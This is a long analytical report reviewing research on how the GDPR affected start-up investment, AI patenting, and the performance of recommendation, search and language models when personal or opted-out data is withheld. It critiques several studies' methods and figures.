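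The evidence that small firms suffered more is decent but not uniform. When Frey and Presidente measured size by employees or assets, smaller firms lost more profit, but when they measured it by sales, there was no difference. They urge caution because their database contains too few small firms. In the German survey, the smallest firms complained less than the largest (32.9% against 40.5%), although small and young firms lost the most sales from radical innovations. Some small firms may also avoid compliance costs by ignoring the law. The experts Decarolis and Firullo interviewed described widespread non-compliance among small companies, which regulators seldom inspect.

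Of this evidence, the findings on fixed costs apply most directly to safety rules, because testing a model costs roughly the same whether its developer has a hundred customers or a hundred million. That burden is heavier for small developers, but legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting them, whereas the GDPR binds companies of nearly every size.

### Fewer entrants, larger incumbents

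The GDPR favours large firms through consent as well as compliance costs, because people tend to give consent to companies they already know. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a study of a large telecoms company in which 72% of customers agreed to some data collection, but only 3.5% agreed to let it share their data. A new company without customers depends on data from others, so it loses the most. The web-tracking industry followed the same pattern. When websites cut back on outside tools in 2018, they mostly kept the biggest suppliers, and concentration rose by 17%, according to Silicon Continent. Google and Facebook gained the most, though the effect weakened over time.

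American firms have come to dominate the new market for GDPR compliance software. Martin and von Grafenstein count this software as real innovation that Europe largely failed to capture.

Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR did significant harm, but they base this less on measured effects, which they concede are mostly small, than on the surveys and the worry that small losses add up. In Bitkom's surveys since 2020, between 56% and 100% of companies have reported that the GDPR made innovation projects fail or stopped them from starting. A result of 100% is hard to believe of any broad sample of businesses, and the ZEW surveys give much lower figures. But Martin and von Grafenstein assessed the evidence critically, rejecting the app study and the cloud study's estimate of the cost of data, and still concluded that the harm was real. They are probably right that the GDPR did harm,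 and the investment data support them best. The size of the harm is much less certain, because almost all the estimates end by 2021.

The studies therefore make a fair case that the GDPR reduced entry and helped incumbents. This finding about innovation is compatible with any effect on AI capability, because none of the researchers measured how well an AI system performed. Concentration might even favour capability for a while, since training the most capable models takes more money than most start-ups can raise. In that case, a law that protects large companies would change who builds the best models more than how good those models are.

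Not all of today's leading AI developers were incumbents. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and a region that discourages new companies may miss the next leading developer. American investors seem to have become more reluctant to lead funding rounds for Europe's data-heavy start-ups, and a new AI laboratory needs that kind of backing. To show that this held back AI capability, researchers would have to follow start-ups that lost funding and show that they would have built better models than the ones that exist.

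## AI patents after the GDPR, and Europe's gap with the United States

The researchers who counted funding deals and apps did not look at AI inventions, which can be studied through patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. Each application lists the inventors, their countries and the technology, so researchers can sort millions of applications by place, year and subject, and compare countries that have the GDPR with countries that don't.

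Three recent patent studies disagree about the GDPR's effect on AI innovation. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) found that the law reduced AI patenting in the EU and moved it towards methods that need less data. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) put the loss at 10.8%. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) concluded that the law had not suppressed innovation. Much of the disagreement comes from which patents the studies counted and which start date they used for the law.

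| | Frey and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues | Tomić and Dragičević |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents counted | AI | AI, at the US patent office | Computer security and cryptography, at the European Patent Office |
| Coverage | 57 countries, 2010–2021 | 48 countries, 2000–2019 | EU, US and rest of the world, 2015–2022 |
| Law dated from | 2018 | 2011 | 2018 |
| Result for the EU | Slightly fewer AI patents, more of them data-saving | 10.8% fewer AI patents | Patents up 22.6%, against 47.4% in the US |

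### Whether Europeans patented less AI

Yoon and colleagues used 559,962 AI patents to compare EU countries with countries that have looser privacy laws. They left out six countries, including Japan, South Korea and Israel, whose laws are about as strict as the GDPR. They got similar results when they counted AI publications or AI companies instead of patents.

The study dates the start of the GDPR too early, to 2011, when the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, set out its approach to reforming the 1995 rules. Of the nine years the study counts as "after the GDPR", five came before the EU adopted the law, and only the last 19 months came after it began to apply.

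Yoon and colleagues argue that inventors respond when a regulation is announced, before it is enforced. Some may, but most firms still weren't ready for the GDPR in May 2018, and it is hard to believe that they had been cutting back on AI research because of it since 2011.

The choice of 2011 is also unlucky, because in 2012 a neural network trained on graphics chips won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Companies then began investing heavily in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, usually on a great deal of data. In this study, any region that was slow to join the boom will look as if privacy law had held it back. Yoon and colleagues report that their finding holds when they drop the countries with the most people and the most patents, so American and Chinese growth can't be the whole explanation. But Europe may also have been slower than the remaining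 countries, for reasons unrelated to privacy. Yoon and colleagues also found that the two groups of countries had followed similar trends before 2011, but that can't rule out the effect of a boom that began a year later.

The obvious fix is to date the law from 2016 or 2018 instead. Yoon and colleagues tried this, but they mention it only in a footnote, where they write that the effect "holds" and give no numbers. Even with numbers, the check would be weak, because a slow drift that began before the law would also make the effect appear to hold.

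If EU countries were already falling behind, choosing a later start date for the GDPR can make its estimated effect larger even if the law did nothing. Suppose the GDPR has no effect, but from 2012 EU countries fall behind by two more percentage points every year, reaching 16 points by 2019. If a researcher dates the law from 2011, the average shortfall from then on is 8 points. If the researcher dates it from 2018, the average shortfall is 15 points in 2018 and 2019 and 2.3 points across all the earlier years, so the estimated effect is nearly 13 points. The study's year-by-year estimates show a significant gap in every year after 2011 except 2012, which looks more like this kind of drift than a reaction to a law adopted in 2016.

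Yoon and colleagues also made an arithmetic error. Their model uses logarithms, and they read its coefficients directly as percentages, which is roughly right only for small numbers. The 10.8% should be 10.2%, a minor difference. But the same error led them to report that EU countries with low scores for "indulgence", a measure of how freely a culture lets people enjoy themselves, produced about 103% fewer AI patents, which is impossible. The correct figure is 64%.

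The Bay Area Council, a Californian business lobby, already presents the study as a lesson for AI regulation in *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*.

Frey and colleagues found a much smaller loss. They compared patenting before and after the law took effect, and looked at how much each applicant depended on EU markets. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, total AI patents from EU firms fell by 1.1% after 2018. The two studies cover different patents, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if both are roughly right, most of the gap that Yoon and colleagues measured must have some other cause.

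Other evidence suggests that there may have been no loss. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no significant effect on AI patenting. This is weak evidence, partly because Israel's privacy law is one of the strict ones that Yoon and colleagues excluded. Tomić and Dragičević found that European applications for core AI patents were 97.9% higher in 2021 than the average for 2016–2020, compared with 78.6% for American ones. They present this as a test of the AI Act, but the European Commission only proposed the Act in April 2021, and nobody had to comply with it that year. The result is more useful as evidence about the GDPR, which had applied for three years by then, though it covers only one year at the European Patent Office.

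The most likely effect is therefore a loss of about 1%, and it could be zero. Even the largest estimate, a loss of 10.8%, would make little difference to Europe's position. In *Owning the Intelligence*, Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues (2025) counted the AI patents that applicants from each country obtained between 2010 and 2023. The EU had 16,689, the United States 80,371 and China 220,463. If the GDPR had cost the EU 10.8% of its AI patents throughout that period, including the years before it took effect, the EU would have had about 18,700 without it, which is still less than half of South Korea's total.

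### A change of direction

Frey and colleagues also examined what kind of AI Europeans patented, sorting the patents by how much data the method needs. Deep learning counted as data-intensive. The data-saving class includes rules-based systems, in which people write the rules by hand, and Bayesian methods, which start from explicit assumptions and adjust them as evidence comes in. It also includes transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another, and synthetic data, or artificial training examples.

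Worldwide, AI patenting moved strongly from data-saving to data-intensive methods during the 2010s, while applicants exposed to the GDPR moved slightly the other way. For EU applicants, the blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* reports a rise of 1.6 percentage points in data-saving patents and a fall of 1.5 points in data-intensive ones. Martin and von Grafenstein give the same numbers as percentages, which can mean a smaller change. If data-intensive patents started at 30%, for example, a fall of 1.5 points would be a 5% cut. Under either reading, the shift is small next to the worldwide move.

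The economic theory of *directed technical change* holds that inventors pursue profit, so a change in the price of something also changes what people invent. When governments put a price on carbon emissions, for example, companies patented more clean technology and less that burns fuel. Daron Acemoglu, the economist most associated with the theory, showed that the direction of invention depends on how easily one input can replace another. When data becomes expensive, a firm that can easily use computing power instead will improve its use of computing power, while a firm that can't gains most from methods that get more out of the data it still has. The cloud study found that data and computation are poor substitutes, so the theory predicts a turn towards data-saving methods.

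In 1995 the business scholars Michael Porter and Claes van der Linde argued that well-designed regulation pushes firms into innovations that repay some or all of the cost of complying, an idea known as the *Porter hypothesis*. Research on environmental rules gives reasonable support to the weak version, that regulation prompts some innovation. Economists still dispute the strong version, that regulated firms end up more competitive than they would otherwise have been.

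The patent evidence on the GDPR fits the weak version but not the strong one. In their earlier study of company accounts, Frey and Presidente found that firms exposed to the GDPR patented more compliance technology, such as tools for managing consent, but their total number of patents didn't change. In the AI study, European firms' data-saving patents rose but their total fell. American companies also kept a wide lead in data-saving patents, so the GDPR didn't give Europe an advantage even in the kind of AI it encouraged.

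Presidente (2025), in *The Technological Paradigm, Stupid*, nevertheless thinks that data-saving AI is Europe's best chance. Presidente argues that American companies have two decades' head start in collecting user data, so European firms are unlikely ever to beat them at data-intensive AI and should try to make it obsolete. This strategy depends on a new kind of AI, and nearly two years later the most capable models are still very large neural networks. The line between data-intensive and data-saving AI has also blurred, because developers now routinely train a language model on an enormous amount of text and then adapt it to particular tasks, which is both data-intensive and a form of transfer learning.

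Frey and colleagues also found that the GDPR strengthened established companies' position in AI patenting, which fits the evidence on start-ups. But patenting around the world was becoming more concentrated in established firms during those years, so some of this shift would probably have happened without the GDPR.

### Security and cryptography patents

To test the GDPR's effect, Tomić and Dragičević counted about 120,000 patent applications in computer security and cryptography, because inventions that protect privacy tend to fall into these categories. The GDPR creates demand for these products, so the test can't show how the law affected AI, which could have suffered even if encryption prospered.

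Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, European applications in these fields grew by 22.6% and American ones by 47.4%. Tomić and Dragičević stress that the European number never fell, but a law can slow growth without reversing it. If European applications had grown at the American rate, there would have been about a fifth more of them.

The authors then limited the count to patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. On this measure, European applications grew by 70.9% and American ones by 44.2%, a difference of about 27 percentage points. They call these patents "high quality" and conclude that the GDPR cut out low-value applications while good ones increased.

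This conclusion depends on a questionable filter. Economists often treat a patent as valuable if its owner paid to protect it in Europe, the United States and Japan, whereas this filter considers only where the inventors and applicants are based. A team with members in Munich, Paris and Eindhoven passes, while a team with members in Boston, Seattle and Austin doesn't. EU research grants often require partners from at least three countries, so a rise in such patents could reflect more cross-border projects. The reversal probably shows a real change in European collaboration, but it is poor evidence about patent quality.

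The paper's synthetic control is more careful, and it points to some harm. It compares the EU with a weighted average of the United States (70%) and Japan (30%), which tracked the EU well before 2018. Afterwards, the EU's share of patenting in these fields fell 4.6 percentage points below that average. To test whether this could be chance, the paper repeats the exercise for each of the 11 comparison countries, as if each had adopted the GDPR. The EU's result ranked third out of 12, which gives a p-value of 0.25, so a result at least this bad would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

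The p-value of 0.25 does not show that the law had no effect. With only 12 cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.08, so even a very large effect could not have met the usual 0.05 threshold. Japan is also a questionable choice for the stand-in, because its privacy law is one of those that Yoon and colleagues considered too similar to the GDPR to include. If Japan's law slowed patenting there, the study understates the GDPR's effect.

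### How much of the research gap regulation explains

Tomić and Dragičević estimate that regulation explains only 1.7% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. They used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, measuring research and development spending as a share of GDP. They estimated how this spending varies with each of six factors across the countries, then multiplied each estimate by the difference in that factor between the EU and the United States. For example, one extra percentage point of high-tech industry in an economy goes with 0.042 percentage points more research spending. If the American high-tech share were 10 points higher than Europe's, this would account for 0.42 points of the gap.

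| Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Industry mix | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market size and integration | 8% |
| Regulation | 1.7% (range −4.0% to 9.7%) |

The shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap. A country with a large high-tech industry, for instance, usually has deep capital markets too. The table therefore can't show how much of the gap would close if Europe fixed any one factor.

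A bigger problem is that the 1.7% figure for regulation has almost nothing to do with the GDPR. Tomić and Dragičević measured regulation with the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which scores how far a country's rules restrict competition, through things like licensing requirements and state ownership of companies. Every EU country has the same GDPR, yet their scores on this index differ.

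The estimated relationship is also slightly positive, so more heavily regulated countries spent a little more on research. Taken literally, heavier regulation in Europe would narrow the gap instead of explaining 1.7% of it. The relationship is too weak to distinguish from zero, so this isn't evidence that regulation helps, but it makes the 1.7% even harder to interpret. If the GDPR reduced venture investment, as the studies of American investors suggest, that effect would count under venture capital, not regulation.

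The paper also states that the research gap widened gradually, from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, with no acceleration when any of the EU's laws arrived, but its own figures don't support this.

| Research spending, % of GDP | EU | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–17 | 1.98 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| 2018–20 | 2.13 | 3.21 | 1.08 |
| 2021–23 | 2.22 | 3.55 | 1.33 |

The gap was about as wide in 2015–17 as in 2005, so almost all of the widening happened around or after the time the GDPR began to apply. This is weak evidence against the GDPR, because European research spending rose throughout and the gap grew only as American spending rose faster. A European privacy law is unlikely to have caused that, and the American technology boom is a much more obvious explanation.

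Their figures for digital services are more useful, since these industries are the closest to AI. From 2010 to 2022, European companies in this sector spent between 15% and 18% as much on research as American ones, with no visible break in 2018. A fall from 18% to 15% would be a relative loss of a sixth, so the data don't rule out a moderate effect. But European companies were already spending less than a fifth as much as American ones in 2010, eight years before the GDPR applied.

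### Capital markets, industry mix and the "false choice"

That early gap is the best support for Bradford's "false choice" argument that Europe has few large technology companies because of deeper problems that weaker digital rules would not fix.

One cause of Europe's gap with the United States is the difficulty of growing across Europe. A start-up in Texas can sell to more than 300 million people in one language and under largely similar laws, while one in Estonia must deal with different languages, tax systems and consumer rules across the 27 EU countries. European companies also rely more on banks, which want collateral that a young software firm doesn't have, whereas American pension funds and other large investors put far more into venture capital. Some European bankruptcy laws make it harder for a founder to start again after a failure, so fewer people take the risk. Finally, the United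 States has been much better at attracting skilled immigrants, many of whom have founded or led its technology companies.

*Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, also points to Europe's mix of industries. Europe's share of the world's high-tech research spending fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, while the United States' share fell from 55% to 53%. Europe had specialised in industries such as cars, which generally spend a smaller share of their revenue on research than software companies do. A country whose largest companies make cars will therefore spend less on research overall than one whose largest companies make software, even if each carmaker is as inventive as its rivals.

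The difference in AI funding is even larger. According to Bruegel, private investors put $471 billion into AI in the United States from 2013 to 2024, $119 billion in China and about $50 billion in the EU. Public money doesn't explain the difference. Presidente estimates that the EU's main recovery fund has spent about €4 billion a year on digital projects of all kinds, and that the US government spends just over $3 billion a year on AI. Tomić and Dragičević attribute a third of the research gap to public spending, but their figure covers research in every field, and AI depends unusually heavily on private money.

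Tomić and Dragičević also challenge the common belief that Europe loses its AI researchers to America. In every year from 2018 to 2022, European organisations applied for more AI patents on inventions by people living in the United States than American organisations did on inventions by people living in the EU, though the lead shrank from 47 patents in 2018 to 22 in 2022. But these figures record where inventors live, not where they came from. A French researcher who moves to California and joins Google counts as an American inventor working for an American company. Because the figures don't capture emigration, they don't refute Bradford's point about immigration.

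Bradford argues convincingly that the GDPR didn't create the gap and that repealing it wouldn't close it. The law could still have put European companies further behind, and the evidence on venture capital suggests that it did for some young ones. Weak capital markets could even make the GDPR more harmful, since a start-up that has trouble raising money has less to spend on lawyers. People who use the GDPR to argue against safety rules usually need the stronger claim that regulation explains why Europe fell behind, which Bradford is probably right to reject.

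### Why patents say little about the best models

Patents are a reasonable measure of some kinds of invention, but a poor measure of how capable a country's best AI is. China has nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States, yet American companies have the most capable models. Santarlasci and colleagues found that American patents were the most influential, judging by how often later patents cited them. Citations are a better guide than patent counts, but they don't measure how well companies' AI systems perform.

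One reason is that many advances never become patents, which *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) acknowledges as a limitation of its patent data. AI researchers publish many of their ideas openly, and companies keep others secret because a patent application would show competitors how the method works. Another reason is that much of the progress in language models has come from scale. Presidente cites estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million on computing power to train GPT-4, and Google $191 million on Gemini Ultra. Patent counts miss this spending because buying more computing power isn't an invention. They also give a new way to train a leading model the same weight as a neural network that adjusts a washing machine.

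Counts of AI patents also depend on how the patents are identified. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods and found that the choice affects the conclusions. Yoon and colleagues count about 560,000 AI patents from the US patent office alone, excluding Japanese and South Korean inventors, while Santarlasci and colleagues count at most about half a million worldwide. Europe's standing also depends on the patent office. At the European Patent Office, applicants from its 39 member countries have led in computer technology in recent years, according to the office. Worldwide, EU applicants hold about 4% of the AI patents counted by Santarlasci and colleagues.

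A better outcome to measure would be model performance. Researchers can give the best model from each region the same tests and measure how many months pass before one region's best matches another's. Bruegel cites an estimate that China's best models were about two months behind America's in early 2026. This kind of lag is much closer to what people mean when they warn that rivals will pull ahead. But developers can train for particular tests, and older tests soon become too easy. Assigning a model to a region can also be hard. Google DeepMind, for example, does much of its research in London, under a British version of the GDPR, but its models count as American.

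Measuring the lag would not isolate the effect of privacy law either. Europe has very few developers of the most capable models and had almost none before 2018, so a difference-in-differences study would have no baseline. It is more direct to build or run the same AI system with and without the data that a privacy rule would remove, and compare how well it works.

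## Prediction, recommendation and search when people withhold their data

Patents and start-ups are only indirect measures of the AI that people use. The GDPR could more plausibly harm systems that predict what someone will buy or click on, because these rely on personal data. Some researchers have compared such systems before and after a change in the rules, and others have removed data from a working system to see what happened.

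### Travel websites after the GDPR

Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied a company that places advertisements on the websites of many large online travel agencies. When someone searches one of these sites for a flight or a hotel, the company's machine-learning model estimates the probability that they will buy there. If the probability is low, the company shows them offers from rival agencies and earns money when they click. It recognises returning visitors by cookies, small files stored in their browsers. If visitors refuse these cookies, as the GDPR allows, the company gets no data about them and shows them no advertisements.

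Aridor and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare travel sites in five EU countries, including the United Kingdom, with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia from April to July 2018. After the GDPR took effect, the company saw 12.5% fewer cookies and recorded 10.7% fewer searches. Some sites hadn't added a proper consent notice, so the declines would probably have been larger with full compliance.

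The visitors who remained were easier to track. Before the law, about 6% of the cookies on European sites turned up again four weeks later, and the GDPR raised that figure by half a percentage point, a relative increase of about 8%. Much of the increase seems to come from people who were already avoiding tracking by deleting their cookies or using blockers that gave them a new identity after every search. A person who searched five times this way looked like five people who each searched once and never came back. When these people refused tracking instead, the extra visitors disappeared from the data. Aridor and colleagues also found weaker signs that people consent more readily on sites they use often, which would leave the company with a larger share of regular customers.

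One measure of the model's accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen buyer higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer. The AUC increased slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero. A second measure, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.013, which was statistically significant.

Aridor and colleagues attribute the second result mostly to a change in the mix of visitors. Suppose a model gives every buyer a 40% chance of buying and every non-buyer a 10% chance. The squared error is 0.36 for a buyer and 0.01 for a non-buyer, so the average is 0.045 when 10% of visitors buy and 0.0485 when 11% do. The average error rises even though the model's error for each kind of visitor is unchanged. The actual share of searches by buyers rose by about 0.9 percentage points after the GDPR.

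On the central estimates, this can't be the whole explanation. Replacing a non-buyer with a buyer raises the squared error by at most 1, so a shift of 0.9 percentage points could add at most 0.009 to the average. But the estimate of the shift is imprecise, and errors fell slightly among both buyers and non-buyers, so it is reasonable to conclude that accuracy barely changed.

That conclusion covers only the law's first eight weeks and the sites for which the researchers had purchase data. It also covers only people who agreed to tracking, because the company made no predictions for anyone else.

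Clicks on the company's advertisements fell by 13.5%. Advertisers gradually raised their bids by about 12%, probably because they could see more clearly which clicks led to sales. Suppose five people click on an advertisement and three buy, but one of the buyers blocks cookies. The advertiser can trace only two sales to five clicks, or 40%. If that buyer instead refuses tracking and drops out of the data, the advertiser sees two sales from four clicks, or 50%, which is closer to the true 60%. The company's revenue fell sharply at first and then partly recovered. The estimated fall for the whole period is about 17%, but the estimate is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

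### Why a model can spare some of its data

Data has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each extra example helps less than the one before, so a model can lose a tenth of its data without getting noticeably worse.

Suppose 10% of a travel site's visitors buy something, and the site estimates that share from a random sample of n visitors. Its estimate will typically be off by about √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), or 0.3/√n, so quadrupling the sample halves the error.

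| Visitors in the sample | Typical error (percentage points) | Typical error after losing 12.5% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

Losing an eighth of the data makes the error about 7% larger in every row. With a million visitors, the difference is 0.002 points, which no one would notice. The site would have to lose three quarters of its data to double its error.

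Real models learn many patterns at once, and their errors don't follow the square root exactly. But they too usually improve less with each additional piece of data, which is easiest to see in search engines.

### Search engines and rare queries

A search engine uses records of what people click to improve its rankings. If most people who type a certain query skip the first result and click on the third, the engine can move the third result up. Privacy rules may limit how long it can keep these records.

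Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied what happened when European data-protection authorities pressed search engines to keep their records for less time. Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut it from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. The paper measured how often British internet users searched again or went straight from one search site to another, both of which suggest that they hadn't found what they wanted. It found no significant increase after either cut, and no significant change when Yahoo lengthened the period to 18 months in 2011.

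The estimate for Bing is much more precise than the one for Yahoo. On average, each search site in the sample received 0.85% of the clicks that left a search engine. In the two-month comparison, the margin of error for Bing rules out an increase in its share of more than about 0.03 percentage points, while an increase of 0.2 points for Yahoo, about a quarter of the average, would still fit the data.

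The test was also less demanding than it sounds, because the search engines mostly anonymised their old records instead of deleting them. Microsoft, for example, removed the internet address attached to each Bing search but could still learn from what people had typed and clicked. Chiou and Tucker's result therefore suggests that search engines can do without knowing who made a search several months ago, but it provides little evidence about the effect of losing the searches themselves.

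Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated the value of the searches by taking 43,991 search terms that Bing had not seen for at least a year and following them for the next 12 months. As searches for a term accumulated, Bing changed which result it put first, and people clicked on the first result more often. The researchers counted only the improvement from these ranking changes, because people's interest in a topic also changes over time.

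They found that the click rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. By their formula, going from 1 search to 100 raises it by about 2.9 percentage points, and going from 100 to 10,000 adds about 3.8. On average, each search in the first range raises the click rate nearly 80 times as much as each search in the second. If Bing had Google's data as well as its own, its average click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. By the same formula, if Bing lost an eighth of its searches, about the share of cookies that the travel company lost, its click rate would fall only to about 23.4%.

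Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative because it rests on strong assumptions, including that extra data helps only by changing the order of the results. Microsoft supplied the records, but the finding suits Google, which has long argued that its lead doesn't come from having more data.

The average hides the results for rare queries. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. Cliqz ran the same queries through the same algorithm using between 0.1% and 100% of its data on past searches. People then rated a sample of the results on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine or how much data had produced them.

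For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz's results were then about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and still rising when all the data was used. A search engine with little data may have nothing to learn from for a rare query. If ten people have clicked on a link and the search engine keeps only 1% of its records, that link's count drops to zero.

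These rare queries made up 74% of searches in the Cliqz data, but only because Cliqz was small. A query that its users made once a week may reach Google many times a day. At Bing, which is much larger, 38.7% of searches were for terms searched fewer than 100 times in a year. A rule that removes the same share of every search engine's data would hurt a small one more than a large one, because more of its queries are rare enough that losing data makes the results much worse.

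Both studies use data from before search engines added chatbots. A language model can often interpret a question that no one has typed before, so search engines may depend less on click records for rare queries now than they did in 2020 or 2022.

### Taking personal data out of recommendations

The results are very different when a system loses its data about the person it is serving. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on Alibaba, China's largest shopping platform. The experiment stopped the recommendation algorithm from using personal data for a random subset of 555,800 customers and compared them with customers whose data the algorithm still used.

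In the working-paper version, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2021) reported a "very sharp decrease" in clicks, the number of products viewed and the value of sales. The algorithm also concentrated its recommendations on fewer products. Small, specialised sellers lost the most and large, well-known ones lost little, according to USC Marshall, a business school where Sun has taught. Browsing and purchases fell most for women, people in smaller cities and customers new to the platform.

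An invented example shows why large amounts of data on other people didn't prevent this. Suppose 60 of every 100 customers want running shoes and the other 40 each want something different, such as fishing line or violin strings. A platform with perfect statistics about its customers overall, but no information about each visitor, does best by recommending running shoes to everyone. It will be wrong 40% of the time, and data on another million customers won't help. This hurts people with unusual tastes and the shops that serve them.

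A platform may have millions of records in total but only ten purchases by a particular customer, so each extra record about that person still improves its predictions a lot. The result for new customers is a little surprising because the platform had the least data about them to lose. They may have relied more on recommendations because they didn't yet know what the site sold, while regular customers could search for what they wanted.

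Personal data seems to matter less in search, where people type what they are looking for. In a study summarised in the Marketing Science Institute's *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning*, personalised rankings raised clicks on the top result by 3.5% and reduced the average error in the ranking of clicked results by 9.4%. These gains are useful, but people can find most things without them.

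Data on one person can also improve results for others. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) used Yahoo search records to show that a search engine learns more efficiently from its users as a whole when it has more data on each of them. One person's series of searches can reveal, for example, that people who type a vague phrase usually go on to type a more precise one. A rule that cut every history short could therefore slow learning for everyone, even if the total number of searches stayed the same. The travel data is consistent with this, since the model may have improved slightly once the people with broken histories were gone.

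The Alibaba experiment restricted personalisation more than the GDPR does, because the GDPR allows a company to personalise for people who consent. Customers who value recommendations can consent to them, so the average loss under a consent rule should be smaller than in an experiment that chose people at random. New customers are probably an exception, since they have had little time to learn to trust the company. Three of the paper's five authors worked for Alibaba, which had an interest in the result, but random assignment makes the direction of the result hard to doubt.

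The experiment is still the best evidence that privacy rules can make an AI system worse for its users. It shows a large loss of output quality, but the algorithm was as capable as before and customers in the comparison group still benefited from it.

### When the people who leave are different

The square-root rule assumes that a company loses data at random. But people who refuse tracking differ from those who accept it, so a model trained only on those who accept will have errors that more data from the same group can't fix. Statisticians call this *selection bias*.

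Suppose the travel site's true buying rate is again 10%, but 12.5% of its visitors refuse tracking, and only 3% of these buy, compared with 11% of those who accept. From the visitors it can track, the site will estimate a rate of 11%, one point too high. With 10,000 visitors, the typical random error is about 0.33 points, so the bias is three times as large. With a million visitors, the random error falls to about 0.03 points, but the bias is still one point.

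The bias equals the share of people who refuse multiplied by the difference between the two groups, here 0.125 × 8 = 1 point. It can become large when most people refuse. At the telecoms company where only 3.5% of customers let it share their data, the same difference would produce a bias of 7.7 points. An outside firm using that data would estimate a buying rate of 11% when the true rate was about 3.3%.

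This bias did the travel company little harm, because it only needed predictions about the people who had stayed in its data. Its old data was also biased, because people who deleted their cookies made ordinary customers look less loyal than they were.

The bias matters more when a system has to work for everyone. If a hospital trains a diagnostic model only on patients who consent, and people with a stigmatised illness are more likely to refuse, the model will underestimate how common the illness is and may miss it in later patients. The hospital can partly correct for this by giving more weight to consenting patients who resemble those who refused, but only using traits it knows for both groups, such as age. The illness may be what the patients who refused wanted to keep private.

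## Language models trained under data restrictions

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. It can usually do without some of its data more easily than a hospital's diagnostic model can, because most facts appear on many web pages. How much performance it loses depends on how its developers restrict the data. Leaving some pages out has reduced performance very little in the experiments so far. Keeping every page but changing the training method so that no single passage has much influence on the model has set performance back by about five years.

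### Leaving out pages whose owners object

Website owners can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (automated programs) that may not collect their pages. Since mid-2023, a growing number of publishers have used it to block AI companies' crawlers. Their older pages often remain available for training, because developers use web archives that go back as far as 2008, and those pages were collected under the rules in force at the time. A newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 may still have its 2015 articles in an archive.

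Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the difference in performance when a model's developer leaves out pages whose owners block AI crawlers. They call this difference the *data compliance gap*. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web text, and removed every page whose owner was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the collection's tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and processed 100 billion tokens in training.

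On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the opted-out pages averaged 42.8%, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that the missing pages made no difference to general knowledge.

The comparison is less informative than it looks. The 0.3-point lead of the model without the pages comes entirely from Winogrande, a test with two possible answers to each question, on which it scored 57.5% and the other model 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the model with all the pages was ahead by about 0.3 points on average. Both models were also too weak to have much knowledge to lose. They scored 20.2% and 20.8% on a common-sense test with five answers to choose from, about what guessing would give. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four answers each, both scored 32.0%, not far above the 25% from guessing.

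Both models also trained on the same amount of text, equal to roughly 2% of the approximately 4.5 trillion tokens left in the reduced collection. The experiment therefore measured the effect of losing certain kinds of pages, not the effect of having less text. A developer that already uses nearly every good page on the web would face both, but the additional harm from having less text is probably small because more data brings diminishing returns.

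### What the missing pages contained

The sites that had opted out were mostly in news, science and technology, and health. Fan and colleagues found that the model trained without them did worse on facts from tables and lists and was easier to mislead with deliberately altered claims.

The clearest loss was in medicine. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without any opted-out pages and trained it on another 100 billion, either with or without the opted-out medical pages. Adding those pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. The medical pages made no clear difference to a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total, so the loss appeared only once the model had enough training to make use of specialist text. These are small effects from single training runs,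 but they suggest that the gap could be wider for larger models.

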